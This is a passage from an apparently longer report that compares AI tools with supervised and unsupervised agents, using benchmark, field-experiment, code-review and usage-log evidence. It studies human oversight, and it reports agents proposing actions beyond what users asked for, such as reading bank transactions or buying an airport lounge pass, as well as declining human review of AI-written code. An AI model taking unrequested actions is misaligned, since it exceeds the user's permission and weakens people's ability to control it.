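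The order of the steps also matters, though it would not change a job's exposure score. In another of their examples, a job has two steps that AI handles fairly well and two that it handles badly. If the two kinds alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the job takes 28 units. If the two that AI handles fairly well are next to each other, AI can run them as a chain, which cuts the total to about 24.

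Improvements in AI can have little effect for a while and then a large one, once it becomes worthwhile for AI to do a longer chain of steps. Demirer and colleagues show this with a two-step job. The firm uses no AI until AI reaches a certain quality, and then uses it for the easier step. At a still higher quality, AI does both steps as a chain, and the benefit of each further improvement jumps. Studies of early assistants could therefore underestimate the later value of agents.

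Some evidence suggests that chains already exist. In the O\*NET data, the average run of neighbouring tasks for which people use AI is 1.45 tasks long, more than chance would produce. In a catalogue of business processes, where practitioners had recorded the order of the steps, the average is 1.16, so most runs in both sources are a single task. A language model supplied the order of the O\*NET tasks, though the researchers checked it in several ways. The data cover where people use AI but not how much time they save, so the large gains from chains remain a prediction.

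A strict tool can also complete some chains of tasks. Demirer and colleagues describe a data scientist who asks AI to run an analysis and draft a report. The AI could do both without acting outside its own workspace. A strict tool has to stop only when a step in the middle changes something outside that workspace, such as emailing a supplier or updating a customer's account. The economic value lost under a tool-only rule therefore depends on how often such steps interrupt a chain, which exposure scores don't measure.

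### Tests of whole jobs without help

A more direct test is to give AI a whole job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) did this with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours. Each AI agent received the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

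In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. AI has improved a lot since, so this result is a poor guide to what current agents can do. It is also weak evidence about how useful AI is as a tool, because an architect might save hours by having AI produce a first set of drawings, even if no client would accept them as they were.

A newer test shows how large the gap between partly doing a job and finishing it can be. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab and its collaborators tested agents on 108 computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim using receipts, bank records and emails. The median job takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The best agent in June 2026, using Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs but earned 54.8% of the available points for partial progress. On an older version of the test, with jobs of about two minutes, leading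 agents score around 80%.

The agents could operate the software well enough. They more often failed because they forgot instructions, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed instead of asking the user, or didn't check their work. A person following the job could catch many of these mistakes, which favours tools and supervised agents over unsupervised ones. Each attempt by the best agent cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed job, not counting the time needed to check which attempts had succeeded.

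### What expert review adds and costs

GDPval, a test that Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2025, is the most useful task-by-task study for judging tools. It covers 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a financial spreadsheet, and OpenAI released 220 of them. Other professionals compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Since the AI returns a finished document and takes no action with it, GDPval measures how well a strict tool performs.

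When the test came out, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. OpenAI sells both of these models, and the tasks include all the necessary instructions and files, which real clients often fail to provide.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time AI saves when an expert reviews its work. On average, an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the AI's version. GPT-5 finished about 90 times faster than the expert. But if the expert reviewed its work and redid every task on which it fell short, the whole process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI, because GPT-5's work was good enough only 39% of the time.

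The next table applies the same formula to better models. It assumes the AI takes about 4.5 minutes per task, review time stays the same, and the expert always recognises inferior work.

| AI's work is good enough | Average time with review | Time saved | Speed compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 min | 11% | 1.1 times |
| 71% | 231 min | 43% | 1.8 times |
| 83% | 182 min | 55% | 2.2 times |
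| 100% | 114 min | 72% | 3.6 times |

With a perfect model, dropping the review would raise the time saved from 72% to 99%, so the reviewed tool would capture about 73% of the gain. With a model that matches or beats the expert on 83% of tasks, dropping the review would add even more to the time saved, but on about one task in six the client would get work worse than an expert's. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage the worse work does, as in the rule for dropping review. Shorter reviews would let tools save much more time with the expert still in charge. If each document took only 30 minutes to review, a perfect model would save 91% of the time.

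### Where the tests and the jobs differ

Most tests of agents cover only a small part of the economy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares 43 tests, containing 72,342 tasks, with US employment and wages. The tests concentrate on computing and mathematics, which employ 7.6% of American workers. Management work is about 88% digital but accounts for only 1.4% of the test examples, and legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%. Among the 43 tests, GDPval has the broadest coverage.

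Wang and colleagues think developers prefer tasks that are easy to describe and whose results are easy to check. That makes the tests a biased guide to the value of autonomy. A programmer can run software tests on an agent's code, but a manager who asks an agent to reorganise a department may not know for a year whether the plan was good. High scores in programming therefore can't show that firms could safely leave agents alone with management work, and the tests' low coverage of management work doesn't show that agents would fail at it.

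Wang and colleagues also found that success drops sharply as tasks involve more steps, even in software engineering. They advise users to find out how complex a task an agent can handle at the reliability they need, then split anything harder into smaller pieces. Splitting tasks can reduce the gains from long chains, however, because each extra piece may need another handover. Until agents become more reliable, long chains will save much less time than they could in theory.

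### Work that is too expensive to do today

These studies can set rough bounds on how much of the value a tool captures in work that people already do. A tool can capture most of the gain if its output is quick to check, or if AI can finish the whole chain of steps before anyone has to act. It may capture half or less if a person has to take over after every short step. But no study here compares a tool, a supervised agent and an unsupervised agent on the same representative set of jobs, so none can give a figure for the whole economy.

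These studies also leave out work that nobody does today because it costs too much, such as rechecking old invoices in the earlier example. O\*NET lists the tasks of existing occupations, the Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers have already completed, and GDPval uses tasks from professionals' current work. Demirer and colleagues explicitly hold the set of steps fixed. *contra acemoglu on ai* makes the broader complaint that Acemoglu claims to estimate AI's overall effect after excluding its most important channels.

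In GDPval, an expert's work on one task cost about $361 on average, reviewing the AI's version cost $86, and running the AI cost less than $1. Suppose a shop owner would pay $200 for a study of competitors' prices. The owner wouldn't buy the expert's study at $361, but an AI study with expert review would be worth buying if the AI were reliable enough. If the study were worth only $60 to the owner, it would make sense only without the review.

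Jobs that make sense only without review are each worth less than $87 to the buyer, but there could be a huge number of them. The owner might want a new price study every morning for every product in the shop. How much the task-by-task studies overstate the value of tools depends on how many people would order work at $1 but not at $87.

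## Experiments and matched comparisons of assistants and agents

Unlike task-by-task studies, which estimate what AI could save, experiments and usage records can measure actual savings. But most of them compare work done with an AI tool to work done without AI. In the earlier example, a tool saves 60 per job and a supervised agent saves 85. Measuring the additional 25 from autonomy would require a trial that compares the agent with the tool.

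*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents took 88.3% less time than people on tasks that both completed. A good tool might have saved those people most of that time, so the figure doesn't show how much autonomy is worth.

### Trials of tools against no AI

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, randomly gave some of its customer service staff access to an AI assistant. The staff answer customers by text chat about refunds, exchanges and late deliveries, often handling several chats at once. The assistant is a strict tool. At the start of each chat, it drafts a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which the employee can use, edit or ignore.

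With the assistant, staff identified problems sooner and finished chats faster. Customers gave higher ratings and wrote shorter messages. But the assistant had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, so it is unclear whether the solutions improved.

The averages also don't reflect what happened to the best staff. Lower-rated employees gained most, while the top fifth got worse ratings and more repeat contacts. Using the assistant made them spend longer away from the chat and reply more slowly, so Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted a routine that already worked. Over-reliance is an unlikely cause, since top performers used the assistant less often than their colleagues did.

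The experiment didn't include an agent that handled these cases alone. But Alibaba's customers talk to a chatbot first and reach a person only if it can't resolve the issue. The results therefore show how much a tool helps with these remaining cases.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reviews studies of AI in customer support, law, consulting and general office work, including a 2025 workplace study by Dillon and colleagues. Most tested early assistants, and most found productivity gains of 15 to 50%. The best-known exception is METR's randomised trial of early 2025, in which experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with AI.

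METR's result is now mainly of historical interest because coding tools have improved a lot since then. A repeat would be useful, but METR (2026) reported selection problems in its follow-up work. If developers hold back the tasks they would hate to do without AI, a trial covers only the tasks where AI matters less and underestimates AI's benefit. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more developers follow the design.

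### An agent against a search tool at Perplexity

The most detailed comparison of an agent with a tool uses data from Perplexity, a company that sells both. Its Search product answers questions with cited sources. Its Computer product, released in February 2026, is an agent that browses the web, runs code, creates files and uses outside services. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, start with a simple model of when each is worth using. A task with *s* steps costs:

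- *f_T* + *m_T* × *s* with the tool
- *f_A* + *m_A* × *s* with the agent

Here *f* is a fixed cost per task and *m* is the cost of each step. The agent has the higher fixed cost, because the user has to specify the job carefully and review the result. It has the lower cost per step, because the user no longer plans and carries out each one. The agent is therefore cheaper only for tasks longer than:

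*s*\* = (*f_A* − *f_T*) / (*m_T* − *m_A*)

In the paper's numerical example, the tool costs 1 plus 17 per step, and the agent costs 18 plus 1 per step. The user has a budget of 87 and four possible tasks, each worth something only when complete.

| Steps in the task | Value | Cost with the tool | Cost with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| 2 | 50 | 35 | 20 |
| 3 | 70 | 52 | 21 |
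| 10 | 200 | 171 | 28 |

With only the tool, the user's best option is to complete the two-step and three-step tasks, which use the whole budget and are worth 120. With both products, the same budget covers all four tasks, worth 340. After subtracting costs, the tool captures 13% of the gain (33 out of 253). On the two tasks the user could already afford, it captures 42% (33 out of 79). Much of the agent's advantage comes from a long task that was too expensive without it, as in the earlier example of rechecking old invoices.

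Review has a fixed cost in the model, so checking ten steps costs no more than checking one. If checking added 8 per step, the ten-step task would cost 108 with the agent, and the user could no longer afford it. The model also omits mistakes that go unnoticed in review.

Yang and colleagues compared the products on the same work by looking for people who had sent almost identical opening requests to both. They sampled 10,000 such pairs, from 8,357 users, between late February and late May 2026. They counted a Computer session only if the agent had done something beyond research, such as running code or creating a file.

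Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. When a session continued, the user's next message showed some dissatisfaction after 10.8% of Computer's responses and 16.6% of Search's. Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions, including 24.2% in which it asked for approval, so it is closer to a supervised agent than an unsupervised one.

Yang and colleagues call the pairs natural experiments, but the users chose when to try both products. Someone who repeats a request may have been unhappy with the first answer, so the sample may overrepresent requests that Search handled badly. Counting only sessions in which Computer acted also removes many requests for which an answer was enough. The pairs are a reasonable sample of work that suits an agent, but they poorly represent the full range of what people ask AI to do.

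### Where the 269 minutes come from

Yang and colleagues estimate, without having timed anyone, that the average task takes 269 minutes with Search and 36 with Computer, a time saving of 87%. They put the cost saving at 94%.

The researchers estimated the 269 minutes by assigning each action in Computer's log the time they thought a skilled professional would need. Running a command counts as 5 minutes, editing a file as 10 and writing a new file as 15. Research actions count as zero, because Search already does them. The 36 minutes consist of Computer's 26 minutes of running time and an assumed 10 minutes, whatever the task's length or difficulty, for the user to write the request and review the result.

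This method can make an error-prone agent look more productive. Suppose an agent writes a program, runs it, gets an error, edits the program and runs it again. The method estimates that a person would need 35 minutes for the same job. Under the same assumptions, a person who got the program right the first time would need only 20 minutes, and an agent that made three more mistakes would appear to save even more human time.

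The cost estimate adds wages for each field to the price of running the AI, which is $4 to $10 per task for Computer. Cost falls more than time mainly because the agent's 26 minutes of work add to the time but not to the wages.

Yang and colleagues checked their estimate in two other ways. They had a language model read each request and estimate how long a person with Search would need, which gave an average of 227 minutes. They also interviewed 25 active Computer users, who reported a median speedup of about 25 times. Neither check timed the work directly, and people who keep using a product are probably the ones it helps most.

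The sensitivity analysis is more persuasive. Computer would still be faster on average unless the assumed times for human actions were about seven times too long, or the user needed about four hours to oversee each task instead of 10 minutes. Computer therefore plausibly saved a lot of time compared with Search, even if the 87% figure is wrong.

However, Search is a weak baseline. The estimate assumes that a person using Search writes all files and code by hand, but an ordinary chatbot can draft both and still be a strict tool. If the chatbot cut the manual work to a seventh, the person would finish in about 38 minutes, almost as fast as with Computer. The paper therefore measures an agent's advantage over an answer engine, which is larger than its advantage over the best available tool.

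Perplexity also has a commercial interest in the result. It makes both products, supplied the data, and employs at least one of the paper's authors. The paper lists its assumptions in enough detail for readers to vary them, but outsiders can't inspect the original requests or judge the finished work.

Even if the 87% figure is accurate, it isn't enough to calculate the share of Computer's time saving that Search captures, which also depends on how long each task would take without AI. Search would capture 12% if that were 300 minutes and 76% if it were 1,000 minutes.

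### Work that people do only with an agent

Yang and colleagues think the most important effect may be that people attempt different work. About 59% of Computer requests fell outside the user's main occupation, compared with 50% of Search requests from the same people. Half of Computer requests were for something new, such as a report or a program, compared with 26% of Search requests.

They also report that 23% of Computer requests involved at least one O\*NET task that never appeared in the Search sample. That figure probably overstates how much new work there was, because many tasks would be missing from the sample by chance. Its 5,000 Search requests averaged 2.4 tasks each, which gives about 12,000 mentions for a list of almost 19,000 tasks. When tasks are grouped into O\*NET's broader detailed work activities, the share falls to 5%.

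Engineers describe similar changes in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026). Respondents gave 44 descriptions of work they had done only because they had an agent, and 36% of these involved an unfamiliar codebase, language or area. Only one respondent said the work would have happened anyway, but more slowly. The question invited examples of new work, so the answers don't measure how common such work is. A chatbot can also guide a programmer through unfamiliar code, so some of this work might not need an agent.

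Agents don't necessarily replace tools. After people started using Computer, they made about one more Search request a day than similar people who hadn't used it. Measuring the value of either product alone misses any gain from having both.

### Coding agents against earlier coding tools

Software development has better records, because programmers' systems log every change. The company Cursor made an agent the default in its AI code editor. According to Cursor's summary of a study by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, companies merged 39% more pull requests (sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review and add to a project) after the change.

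This is close to a test of what an agent adds, because the companies already used Cursor. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that the 39% figure comes from 24 organisations and that the agent didn't raise the rates at which developers fixed or reverted changes. This suggests the extra work wasn't mostly rubbish. But 24 organisations is a small sample, and merged pull requests can vary widely in value.

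*Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) also compares coding assistants directly with agents. It concludes that agents could substantially affect productivity, but warns against adopting them immediately because of limitations in the user experience.

Demirer, who also co-wrote the theory of task chains, makes a broader comparison with Musolff and Yang. They follow more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI:

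- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, which makes it a strict tool.
- "Sync" agents write and edit code alongside the developer.
- "Async" agents complete an assigned task alone and submit the result as a pull request. A person still has to review it before merging, so these are supervised agents too.

Demirer and colleagues match each adopter with a developer who was similarly active exactly one year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people who were quietly using AI. The main measure of activity is the commit, a saved set of related changes. Autocomplete raised commits by about 40%. Adding sync agents raised the total gain to 140%, and adding async agents raised it to 180%.

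On these figures, autocomplete accounted for 22% of the combined gain in commits (40/180). But the autocomplete results come from 2022 and the agent results from 2025, when the underlying models were far better, so a strict tool built on a 2025 model would probably have done better. The people who adopted each tool also differed. The 22% is therefore best read as a low estimate of what a modern tool could capture.

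### From activity to finished software

More code is valuable only if it leads to better or cheaper software. Demirer and colleagues found that the 180% gain in commits came with only a 50% gain in the number of projects developers worked on and a 30% gain in releases, finished versions that users can install. The drop-off was steeper for sync agents, which raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

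The difference between tools and agents is also smaller for releases than for commits. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, about a third of the combined gain. A developer with all three generations of AI makes about twice as many commits as one with only autocomplete (2.8/1.4), but only about 18% more releases (1.3/1.1). Judging agents by commits would therefore greatly overestimate how much autonomy had added to finished software.

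Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the work people still do in reviewing changes and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. At that level, extra code is a poor substitute for the person who has to check it. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some bottlenecks are technical tasks that people have to do because AI isn't good at them. Better agents could remove those bottlenecks, which would narrow the gap between commits and releases.

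The release figures cover only public code, and only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, which a count of releases would miss.

Demirer and colleagues therefore also looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though not equally in all four. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the marketplaces, and a larger share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data don't show which, and they exclude the software that firms write for themselves.

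*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) uses the records of one company that gave its developers a "2x" mandate. As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times the early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

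The number of unreviewed pull requests grew more than those percentages suggest, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. Later there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left about 99 unreviewed. Reviewers were checking more than twice as many changes, but the number that no person checked had grown ninefold. The company also began to approve some changes automatically.

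This is what Gwern's argument about slow humans predicts. It is weaker evidence that bypassing the reviewers was profitable, because the number of pull requests doesn't include the later cost of any mistakes.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The typical rate for those with signs of AI was 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a minority of very active contributors may account for much of it.

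*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors who didn't own the code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people do review AI-generated code, it can take them longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

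Whether a review catches errors matters more than whether it takes place. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch errors by having 36 participants with at least basic Python knowledge each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. All participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

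Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects for which the study had results. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Visible failures were much easier to notice, so a reviewer's success depends heavily on whether there is a visible sign of a problem.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more to check the code than run the required check, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to review its own work. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of this kind but didn't realise what it meant.

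The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of hidden defects, while the six beginners fixed 17%. The success rate rose from 28% to 51% after all participants saw the results of their first three solutions, though practice may explain part of the rise. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, presumably in part because the repair itself took time.

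Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is at most suggestive. But if people relax whenever an agent succeeds, they will review a more reliable agent's work less carefully. The earlier rule for dropping review treats the share of errors caught as constant, but that share may fall as the AI's accuracy rises.

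The 39% catch rate is almost the same as that of the poor reviewer in the earlier example. The reviewers still helped, since without them all 71 defects would have remained. The rate is specific to these tasks. Participants fixed 8% of defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, and they had less at stake than someone checking real work.

Better displays might make an agent's work easier to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, participants asked the agent to compare the prices of annual aquarium passes and daily tickets. Even with a person involved, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The existing display listed the agent's steps at such length that people missed small errors with large effects.

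For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, and their accuracy didn't change meaningfully. Faster checking at the same accuracy would make tools and supervised agents more valuable, and it would count against Catalini and colleagues' view that verification costs can't fall much. But with only 12 participants, a moderate change in accuracy could easily have gone undetected, and participants who missed an error were more confident in their wrong answer when they used the display.

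### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigns the same model to work with or without human approval and then measures the value of the result. The Perplexity study compares two different products. Demirer and colleagues compare tools from different years. The studies of reviewers measure how many mistakes people catch, but include no group in which the agent's work goes out unreviewed.

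The closest study is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the user. The third group set rules beforehand for whole categories of actions, such as spending money.

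| | User decides every action | AI screens actions first | User sets rules beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who decided whether to allow each action still allowed about 40% of the actions they hadn't asked for, so approval before each step was an imperfect safeguard. Some of these actions were harmless, since most people were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight.

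Setting rules beforehand worked worst, mainly because users avoided committing to a decision. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Users had individually approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group.

Yan's study can't be used to estimate the economic value of autonomy, because the agent followed a script and nobody measured what its work was worth. The AI screener also passed all seven unrequested actions to the user, so the first two groups faced the same risky decisions, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. Yan assigned people to groups at random at first, but later recruited extra people only for the third group.

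The missing experiment would randomly assign the same kinds of job to one model working as a strict tool, a loose tool, a supervised agent or an unsupervised agent. The researchers would add up the cost of labour, computing, checking and mistakes in each group. With a fifth group that worked without AI, they could directly calculate the share of the economic value that tool-only AI captures.

Such a trial would have to be large, because rare mistakes may decide the result. If an unsupervised agent makes a serious error on one job in 200, a trial of 200 jobs has a 37% chance of including none. The trial could also have the selection problem METR had, if workers who are used to agents refuse to join a group that has only a tool. The arrangements would be easy to set up, since products such as Claude Code already let the user turn approval on or off.

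## How much autonomy users grant in practice

People who use AI agents already choose how closely to supervise them, and the companies that sell the agents log those choices. The logs show what people do when their own work is at stake, but they can't replace the missing experiment, because people who let an agent run freely may also be more skilled or give it different tasks. Most of the logs concern whether users approve each action, as with a loose tool, or let the AI work while staying able to stop it, as with a supervised agent.

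### A few heavy users of Codex

Johnston and colleagues used OpenAI's records to study how far people have moved from its chatbot, ChatGPT, to its agent, Codex. They found that the number of people using Codex each week grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. They also compared the two products in three groups over roughly the four weeks before 11 June, counting both users and output tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes.

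| Group | People who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | almost all | 99.8% |

The average Codex user with an organisational account generated about ten times as many tokens in Codex as the average account holder did in ChatGPT. For individual accounts, the ratio was about twenty or more. Usage is just as uneven within a profession. The average engineer with an organisational account got 26.8% of their tokens from Codex, but Codex produced 88.3% of these engineers' combined tokens.

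Advocates of agents could cite the 63.3%, although about five in six people with organisational accounts didn't use Codex that month. That is weak evidence that people prefer tools, because many of the non-users have probably never tried an agent, or work for a firm that hasn't connected one to its files.

Habits can change quickly, even among non-engineers. OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex in January, but it produced about 20% of their tokens by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time, and it doesn't limit how much AI its staff use. The 99.8% figure therefore reflects what people choose when an agent is free to them and their employer encourages its use. The share might be much lower at a firm that pays for every token.

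### Why tokens are not value

An agent writes a lot of text that nobody wants for its own sake, such as failed attempts at a program, and all of it adds to the token count. A two-sentence chatbot answer adds almost nothing to the count, even if it saves a manager from a bad purchase.

Token counts can be a misleading measure of how much work gets done. At OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but surely didn't do 13 times as much legal work. The median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens over the same period.

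Token use is somewhat related to value. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index reports that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more tokens. But there are large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

The size of people's requests is a better sign of how much they delegate. Johnston and colleagues used a model to estimate how long each request from a small sample of individual Codex accounts would take an experienced person. The share of these users who, within the month, sent at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The estimates don't show whether Codex finished the work.

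About two thirds of users outside OpenAI never had two agents working at once in the week before 11 June. Among OpenAI staff, only 10.7% kept to a single agent, and 28.6% had at least five running at once at some point. Someone with five agents can hardly read and approve every command, so working this way would be very difficult with tool-only AI rather than supervised agents.

### Approving less and interrupting more

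Anthropic's February 2026 autonomy study has better evidence on how closely people watch an agent. It measures turns in Claude Code, which start when Claude begins working and end when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that newcomers may explain part of the decline, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can do the same work in less time.

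People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval, instead of the default of approving each action, in roughly 20% of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Anthropic interprets this rise as trust that builds with experience, but part of it may reflect which users kept using the product. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. People who disliked working with an agent would have stopped long before reaching that many sessions.

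Experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. This is consistent with granting more autonomy, because someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, while someone who has turned approval off has to interrupt the agent as it works. These users have moved from using AI as a tool to supervising it as an agent.

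People most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or correct it (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions had nothing to do with mistakes, such as the 7% in which people had received enough help to carry on by themselves.

Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of its stops, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it sought approval or confirmation. Perplexity's agent also paused for the user in more than a third of sessions. An unsupervised agent would have to make those choices itself, and some of them depend on what the user wants, which a more capable model wouldn't necessarily be able to infer.

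### Business agents with nobody watching

Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. The earlier figure of 73% with some human involvement is an upper bound because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. When it found none, it was nearly always right. At least about a quarter of the calls therefore had no visible human involvement, although someone may have reviewed the results later, outside Anthropic's view.

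People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, even though complex work leaves more room for mistakes. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come from more experienced users. Complex work also isn't always dangerous. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared to take an irreversible action, such as sending an email to a customer.

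Counting calls gives more weight to businesses whose agents make many calls. A coding agent that edits a file fifty times counts fifty times, while an agent that approves one large payment counts once. The 73% therefore doesn't measure what share of firms run agents unsupervised, or how much money those agents control.

### Which decisions people keep

Users who turn off approval can still make some of the decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the important decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

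If the manufacturer in the invoice example wanted software to catch duplicate bills, a clerk might decide what counts as a duplicate and what to do with one. Claude would decide which files to change and what code to write. Under a strict reading of the tool-only rule, Claude would lose most of its part because a person would have to make every change and run every test.

Each prompt led to about ten actions on average. The average was about eight when the user made most of the execution decisions and about sixteen when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

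People who knew more about the task got more work from each prompt. A typical novice's prompt led to about five actions and an expert's to twelve. Claude found hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions by novices and 28 to 33% of sessions by people with at least intermediate knowledge. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value and month, so the gap doesn't simply come from experts choosing different tasks.

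Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, which weakens the comparison because a smooth session may make the user look more expert. But if the pattern is real, the people who delegated most successfully were those who knew what to ask for and what to check, which complicates the idea that autonomy replaces human knowledge.

### Are users too cautious?

Anthropic concludes from its February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. If so, demand for agents is greater than the usage recorded in the logs, and people will delegate much more once they catch up with what the technology can do. Alternatively, users may hold back because they have learned where agents fail.

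Anthropic points out that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures measure different things. METR's figure is the time a person would need, so a much faster agent could do several hours of human work in a 42-minute turn.

METR's estimate also refers to a 50% chance of success, in tests where failure harms nobody. In the earlier example of a $500 error, review saved money until the agent was 94% reliable. Under the earlier formulas for long tasks, an agent with a five-hour horizon is that reliable only on tasks of up to about 27 minutes if its failure rate is constant, or about 5 minutes if the rate declines. By that standard, users who check the work after each small piece are not obviously too cautious.

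Anthropic also cites the steady growth of the longest turns, which didn't jump when new models came out. This fits the idea that people were learning to use autonomy that existing models could already handle, but it also fits gradual product improvements or a change in the kinds of projects people brought.

Anthropic's internal records are equally ambiguous. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Staff may have discovered that they had been intervening too much, or they may have stepped in less because Claude had improved, in which case their earlier caution was sensible.

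The best evidence for the rival reading is how much people seem to help Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* compares API and chat use in Anthropic's January index. For API requests, Claude's success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. The 19-hour estimate given earlier was for chat, where people can correct Claude along the way.

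The tasks Claude completes half the time are more than five times as long when a person is in the conversation. The person's presence probably explains only part of that difference, since people bring different work to chat. Still, it would be a mistake to treat every human turn as a delay. Fortune (2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has argued that complex work still needs people to direct AI and catch its errors.

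### How Anthropic's own staff supervise agents

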